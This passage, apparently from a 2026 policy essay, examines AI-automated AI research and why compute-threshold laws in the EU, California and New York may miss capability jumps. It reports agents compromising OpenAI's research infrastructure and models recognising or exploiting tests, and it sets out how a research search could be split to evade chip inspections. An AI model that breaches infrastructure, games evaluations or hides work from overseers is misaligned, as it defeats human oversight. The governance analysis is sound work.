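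Growth spurts can make forecasts too high or too low. People who extend the trend during a spurt will expect too much progress. When progress stalls, they may conclude that automated research has reached its limit, although it could speed up again as soon as AI learns to improve the part that was holding it back.

An acceleration could also stay within a narrow range of abilities, because the loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think these skills could improve quickly, along with mathematics, software and other things that are easy to check, while AI's usefulness in the wider economy grew slowly. But an AI system trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover, say, a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use. That discovery could spread the gains to abilities nobody had been working on.

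### Practising without the real world

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed develops the reply about evaluators into a full argument against sudden superintelligence. He grants that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that systems improving themselves inside a data centre would rapidly become superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

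Reed observes that AI models get good at what they can practise. They do well at programming because the internet is full of actual programs. For most other work, it contains only descriptions and advice. Training a model on those, he writes, is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. An algorithm that learns from much less data would help only where some relevant data exists, and he thinks most tasks have none.

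Reed objects to the obvious solution, simulating the missing practice, because researchers who have never had access to the real task can't tell whether the simulation teaches the right thing. Even in programming, he notes, the people who maintain the software would reject nearly half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known test. He also argues, more speculatively, that no simulator, however intelligent, could contain information that doesn't exist until people make their choices, such as what customers will buy. He associates this objection with the economist Friedrich Hayek.

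Reed expects AI to become more capable through deployment in one industry after another, which people outside the companies would notice. Even if an AI system was meant to learn how to learn first and everything else after leaving the data centre, he argues, its developers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning method was best.

His argument is convincing for work whose results depend on markets, politics or slow physical processes. An evaluator can't score a cure for Alzheimer's disease in five minutes. But the argument is not very reassuring about hacking, which an AI system can practise entirely on computers and which a program can score by checking whether the attack gained access. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and it shut down the service used for training until it had added restrictions. In August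 it saw early evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level for hacking under its safety rules.

Reed's claim about learning also looks weaker than it did in May, because Astra has since done very well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The games are far simpler than running a company, and OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar ones. Even so, developers can apparently improve and test at least part of a model's ability to learn in a new setting without deploying it in the economy.

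### How many agents can work at once

The difficulty of doing research in parallel can also limit what AI labour achieves, however good the tests are. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI) that two research teams that make the same discovery have achieved no more than one, whereas two factories doing the same thing make twice as many goods. Doubling the researchers helps only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

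Most economic models of AI research assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell thinks this is implausible. A robot factory couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers worked on it, because somebody has to find the improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Adding more chips wouldn't shorten each experiment in such a series, though using faster chips could.

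A company also couldn't avoid the problem by trying every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that today's technology couldn't even store every possible version of a model with 10 trillion parameters.

Coordination is the other difficulty. The agents have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. Copies of one model also share its biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Copies do have some advantages over people, since they start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. He expects these advantages to make research much easier to run in parallel, but as a one-time gain that doesn't remove the limit on parallel research.

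In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the tools that let them work together. If those tools improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, an intelligence explosion can happen as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, AI research may settle at a faster rate without continuing to accelerate.

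Under his model, a jump could also occur in another way, though he doesn't discuss it. Suppose a company has gradually built up to a million agents but can make good use of only 10,000 at a time. Adding more agents achieves nothing. But if a modest improvement then lets the company coordinate 100,000, its useful research effort immediately rises tenfold.

Nobody has measured how large a group of AI agents can get before extra agents mostly duplicate work. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, for the same length of time. Researchers could then find that size and see how much it increases with better coordination tools. A company with thousands of agents could probably run this experiment in a few weeks.

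### A threshold based on expectations

Anthropic has had to decide how to respond to acceleration in AI research before anyone could measure it well. Its safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the two conditions in the July version of the policy. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration plausibly comes from AI's work on the research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

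There had been a dispute for months over how close Anthropic was to the threshold. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that its argument missed the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version called it plausible that the company did exceed that factor overall. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

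METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra, who has colleagues at METR but didn't work on its assessment, read the evidence in early November and concluded that Anthropic had crossed it.

On 10 November Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Under the policy, expecting the acceleration is enough.

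Acting on a forecast has a clear advantage when progress is fast. If a company waits six months to confirm that its progress has doubled in speed, its models will improve in that time as much as they used to in a year. Confirmation may also never be very precise. METR had eleven weeks and extensive internal data, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3.

Forecasts can easily be wrong, though. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines training compute with the efficiency of algorithms. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. A little over a year later, METR's range for Anthropic already reached a tripling, although that range was based on test scores rather than effective compute and covered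 only one company.

A threshold based on expectations also gives the company more discretion. The company can declare the threshold met early, as Anthropic did, but a less cautious company could keep expecting slower progress than its data implied. The 1.97 figure in August shows how much can depend on rounding. This kind of rule works best if an outside evaluator can see the forecasts and publish its disagreement. METR could publish its conclusions, but readers couldn't check them because of the redactions.

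Because the threshold measures the speed of progress, it can register unforeseen discoveries without anyone having to guess which experiment will succeed or understand why it did. A hundred unexplained improvements or one brilliant idea would count if they raised the overall rate. But nobody can tell from the speed of progress which abilities will appear. To catch unexpected gains, developers have to test widely, including for skills they weren't trying to improve, and preferably before they give a new model much freedom inside the company. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports, however, that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, and many of Anthropic's own benchmarks are close to their maximum scores.

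Developers also need to decide in advance what they will restrict. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by a further 59% within a week. Its researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. That may have been safe, because the restrictions were meant for Astra. But if a company is worried about what its search as a whole might find, restricting one model will hardly slow that search.

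## What this means for laws based on training compute

AI laws have a similar gap, because they mostly apply to one model at a time. The EU, California and New York all decide which developers have extra duties based on how much computation went into training a model. Most of the computation a company uses to look for better methods doesn't count.

### What each law counts

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can competently do a wide range of tasks, has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up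 to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer whose model is above the line can contest the presumption by arguing that the model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers have to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the line.

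California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. Anyone who develops such a model must publish basic information when releasing it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year have heavier duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework.

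New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same compute threshold, counting rule and revenue test as California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident under New York's law, compared with 15 days under California's.

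| | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations |
| Main training run and later training | Counts | Counts |
| Private artificial training data, including discarded data | Counts | No explicit rule |
| Research on better training methods | Doesn't count if it helps only through what people learn | No explicit rule |
| Who has the fullest duties | Any developer with a model above the line on the EU market | Developers with a model above the line and over $500 million in revenue |

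The American laws list what the training compute total must include, but they don't say that the list is complete. A court might accept that generating training data is part of training a model, but it would be much harder to argue that a failed experiment on one model is part of training another.

### Lessons learnt by humans

Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 pieces of artificial data and trains on the best 10, it should count the compute used to generate all 100, because finding the best 10 required all of them.

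But a developer needn't count compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The European Commission's two examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training and failed experiments in generating data. Developers can also leave out compute used for evaluations and for training helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

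So the guidelines treat two similar searches differently. A developer that tries 100 training methods and keeps the best one also needed all 100 to find it, but none of that research counts towards the next model's total. There may be a good practical reason for this, since it would be hard to decide how much of the research belongs in each model's total. A piece of data goes into a particular model, while a lesson about training can improve every model the company builds afterwards, and other companies' models if it gets out.

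The exception is harder to apply when AI agents do the research. If an agent runs the experiments, reads the results and rewrites the training code, as autoresearch does on a small scale, people may learn nothing. Read literally, the exception then doesn't apply, and the experiments would count toward the total under the general rule. The guidelines don't address this case, though the Commission notes that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. The guidelines also aren't binding on developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

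### A search below every threshold

Suppose a company runs 10,000 experiments of 10²¹ FLOP each, or 10²⁵ FLOP in total. With 5,000 H100s running at half their top speed, this takes about 46 days, or about 5.6 million chip-hours, somewhat less than the Allen Institute used to develop Olmo 3. It costs roughly $8 million to $17 million at the chip prices Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5.

Each experiment uses a ten-thousandth of the compute in the EU threshold, and a hundredth of the 10²³ FLOP in the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model of any kind. Suppose the search finds a method that makes training ten times as efficient.

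| What the company trains | FLOP | Above the EU line? | Above the US lines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment | 10²¹ | No | No |
| A model using the old method | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| An equally capable model using the new method | 2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| The same new model, with the search included | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

The new model can do everything the old one could, but the law no longer presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. Including the search, the company has used 40% less compute than the old method needed for one model, and each further model takes a tenth of the old method's compute.

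The model can therefore cross the line or stay below it depending on whether the search compute counts. If AI agents did all the research and the Commission read its exception literally, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the line. But if the company used the method in five such models and divided the search compute equally among them, each model's total would be 4 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

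The company would probably use the gain to build a better model instead of a cheaper one. If it still trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model would be as capable as one that previously required 2 × 10²⁶. The EU rules would cover this model, but California's and New York's wouldn't, even though those states' rules would have covered an equally capable model before the discovery.

A tenfold gain from one search would be unusually large, equal to about two years of progress for the whole field at the threefold yearly gain that Barnett cites. The company also couldn't be sure that a method it found at 10²¹ FLOP would still work in a training run 2,000 times larger. But many smaller gains could together have the same effect, and no law would count the searches behind those either.

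### If the number of attempts matters most

If enough attempts can produce a jump, regulators should monitor the compute used for experiments. They could in principle detect it, because 5,000 advanced chips need a building, a power supply and a supplier. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommend tracking the chips themselves, because few companies make them and secret data centres may be hard to detect. Both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded.

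They also describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a record of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the record by rerunning some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a large training run, the inspectors can conclude that no such run took place. Scher and Thiergart think much of the technology still needs years of development, though physical inspections could begin right away.

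But this system is meant to find large training runs, and a search looks quite different. One of the methods Scher and Thiergart consider most promising is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of, say, 128 chips could still run a model for users but couldn't efficiently join other groups to train one big model. Such a limit would hardly affect the search in the example, because each group can run a whole experiment by itself and only needs to send the others the scores. At half their top speed, 128 H100s finish a 10²¹ FLOP experiment in under four and a half hours.

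Splitting up the search also makes it easier to hide. A single H100 could run one of the experiments in about 23 days, so a company could in theory spread them over hundreds of small sites. Inspectors who ignored small data centres would miss the search. An inspector who saw the records would know how many attempts the company had made, but would also need its success rates to judge how likely a discovery was.

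### If insight matters most

Tracking chips would be much less useful if the important step were an idea. The brain-like system that Byrnes expects would need less training compute than even the 10²³ FLOP threshold for a general-purpose model. That threshold is only indicative, and the Commission accepts that a model below it can exceptionally count as general-purpose. The Commission could also designate the model as posing a systemic risk, but someone would first have to tell it that the model exists and what it can do.

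California's law would miss a small group because of both its compute threshold and its revenue test. The California Legislature acknowledged this gap in the law, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. The law encourages developers to report critical incidents with smaller models but doesn't require them to.

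Compute thresholds can still cover a jump that comes from insight. If a large company has the idea first and uses it in a huge training run, all of these laws will apply. How much time regulators then have depends on how long it takes much smaller groups to do the same. They would have some time if Greenblatt is right that large clusters would be more than a year ahead, but very little if Byrnes is right.

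### If jumps are rare and scale matters most

Training thresholds work best if progress is gradual and most of it comes from bigger training runs. In that case, the most capable models are nearly always those trained with the most compute, and a developer knows how large a run will be before it begins. Gundlach and colleagues' results are encouraging for regulators because the most important efficiency gains were much larger for big models than for small ones, so a group with little compute would benefit less from the same discoveries.

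Training-compute thresholds may catch a jump like Claude Mythos Preview, if Mowshowitz is right that a larger model explains most of it. They wouldn't catch a speedup like Anthropic's since October 2025, which METR is confident didn't come from faster growth in training compute.

Even in this case, legislators have to keep revising the threshold. Training compute grows so fast that the tenth or twentieth developer soon reaches a level that only the leader had reached when the threshold was set. Meanwhile, better methods give the same abilities to models trained with less compute. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026. The same threshold can therefore cover models that are no longer among the most advanced and still miss some that have a particular dangerous ability.

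### Thresholds as a first filter

The best-known defence of compute thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. They argue that training compute is the most suitable measure for an initial filter because it rises with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can verify it. They think models above the threshold should get closer scrutiny, including tests of their capabilities, but they don't think compute alone should decide which safety measures a developer has to take.

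The EU's rules largely follow this approach. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable criterion at present. It allows estimates to be off by 30%, which is accurate enough for a filter. A developer that estimated 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could end up slightly above the threshold, so developers near it have to monitor their totals during training.

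Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, criticised such thresholds the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She concluded that the thresholds governments had written were shortsighted and likely to fail.

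Later developments have supported part of her criticism. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers use after a model's initial training. One is further training, which all three laws count. Another is letting a model do more computation before it answers, which none of the laws count when customers are using the model. So a model below every threshold could still carry out a difficult cyberattack for someone who pays for enough attempts.

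Another weakness is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model's total includes the compute used to generate private training data with the larger model, but not the compute used to train the larger model. An earlier New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models separately, but the amended definition doesn't.

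Bengio and colleagues add that bigger initial training runs still improve models, so a filter based on the size of those runs remains useful. Hooker's argument is strongest against using compute as the only test, which Heim and Koessler also oppose. They differ more over whether a rough filter is worth having. A filter that catches the largest models gives regulators a starting point, but the laws need a working way to deal with the models it misses.

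On paper, the Commission can designate models below the EU's compute threshold. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reports from an internal document that the criteria for designating models were among the rules the Commission gave lower priority for 2026.

The European Commission has also been slow to change the threshold, though it could do so without new legislation. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. An industry group that includes Amazon, Apple and Google called the threshold outdated and complained that the Commission's plan to simplify its digital rules left it unchanged, according to Euronews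 (2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026, tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months, and the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

Raising the compute threshold would let regulators concentrate on fewer models, but more of the efficiently trained ones could then fall below it. The AI Act makes this problem easier to overlook because it defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. A model that can help with a cyberattack doesn't become harmless when better models come out, although people may have improved their defences by then.

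### Capping the compute for research

Governments could go further and limit the compute that researchers use for experiments. Barnett checked how many of the 36 innovations in his catalogue would have been possible under such limits. A cap of eight H100s per developer would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap on total computation equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. He infers that American export controls on chips probably won't slow the development of better algorithms in rival countries, which already have enough hardware.

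Under a hardware cap, a researcher can do more computation by running the same chips for longer, but under a cap on total computation, a researcher who has used up the allowance must wait for the next one. Barnett mentions 10²¹ FLOP a month as a possible allowance. The table shows how long the search from the example above and the published experiments behind several innovations would take under each cap, assuming that the chips run at half their top speed and have enough memory.

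| Work | FLOP | Eight H100s | 10²¹ FLOP a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3 hours | Under a month |
| Shazeer's gated layers | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 39 hours | Under a month |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 1.05 × 10²³ | 10 months | 9 years |
| Multi-token prediction | 3.9 × 10²³ | 3 years | 33 years |
| 10,000 experiments of 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁵ | 79 years | 833 years |

Either cap would make the large search impossible for a single developer but would barely have slowed the transformer's inventors. A research cap therefore protects much better against brute-force search than against insight. But a thousand groups, each using its full monthly allowance, could together do 10²⁴ FLOP of research a month. If they shared their results, they could finish the search in ten months.

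Barnett gives several reasons for caution about his estimate of one half. Published compute figures leave out failed experiments, so the caps might have stopped more of the innovations than he calculates. If Shazeer had needed a hundred times as much compute as he reported, his work would have taken nearly five years under the monthly allowance. But researchers under a cap would stop bad experiments sooner and look for ideas that need less compute, so the caps might have stopped fewer. Barnett also studied only pretraining, and discovering better methods for later stages of training may take more or less compute.

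Compute needs are also rising. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that need substantial computation will use 10²⁴ FLOP. Caps at those levels might slow progress in 2028, and they would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train leading models in 2025. Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but he warns against inferring that nobody can manage this progress. He thinks caps probably need to be combined with other measures, such as legal ones.

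### Other things to regulate

Each of the main alternatives deals with some routes to a capability jump better than others.

| Approach | A large search inside a big company | A small group with a new idea |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for each model | Catches it only if the resulting model is large | Misses it |
| Duties for large developers | Can cover the search as well as the model | Misses it |
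| Capability tests | Can catch the resulting model | Can catch the model if somebody tests it |
| Reports of research compute | Reveal how large the search is | Would probably miss it |
| Limits on research | Could stop it, with inspections | Very hard to enforce |

A company can't escape rules for developers by making one model more efficient. But most of the requirements in California's SB 53 apply only when both the developer and the model pass their thresholds (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). If xAI could match Grok 4 with a tenth of the compute, or about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the new model wouldn't be a frontier model under that law, however much revenue the company had. New York originally used compute to decide which developers were large, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this with the revenue test. Revenue is easy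 to check, but the test misses a startup that has billions from investors and few customers.

SB 53 does cover some research. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. Internal use includes AI agents that work on the company's own research. The EU's position on models that stay inside a company is less clear. The AI Act excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market, but *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies can't assume that in-house models fall outside the Act.

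Capability tests measure the danger more directly and work the same way whether a model's abilities came from search, insight or scale. But testers again have to know that the model exists. Tests also come after a developer has built a model that could be stolen or could misbehave inside the company. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release have become harder to rely on, because models more often recognise that they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the tests.

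Large developers could also report their research compute. A useful report would give the quarterly total, the number and size of the experiments, and the share that AI agents ran without people choosing the experiments. If the number of experiments rose tenfold in a year, regulators would know that surprises had become more likely and could ask for wider testing, though they would also need some information on success rates. Companies already track their chips' workloads for billing and planning, so the main objection is likely to be secrecy. Confidential reports, like California's summaries of internal risks, would partly address that.

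Officials have started to look at the automation of AI research. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, covered it in a briefing to its advisory forum on 16 November. The laws also allow for changes. According to the California Assembly, the state's Department of Technology may advise legislators on which developers the law should cover. From 2028, New York's new AI office must recommend any updates in an annual report.

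Limits on the research itself are the most drastic option. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), researchers at MIRI proposed that governments restrict certain AI research as well as the size of training runs. They argued that if people keep finding more efficient methods, a cap on training compute that is safe today may allow a dangerous model in a few years, and governments would have to keep lowering the cap until it covered ordinary computers.

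Enforcing such limits would be very difficult. Chips are scarce physical objects, but a researcher can work out an idea with a pencil or a few hours on one machine. Governments would also have to decide which research to restrict, when the same method can make training cheaper for both a weapons programme and a hospital. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes could help verify what developers are doing. These would probably work better at a company with hundreds of researchers, any of whom might talk, than in a group of three.
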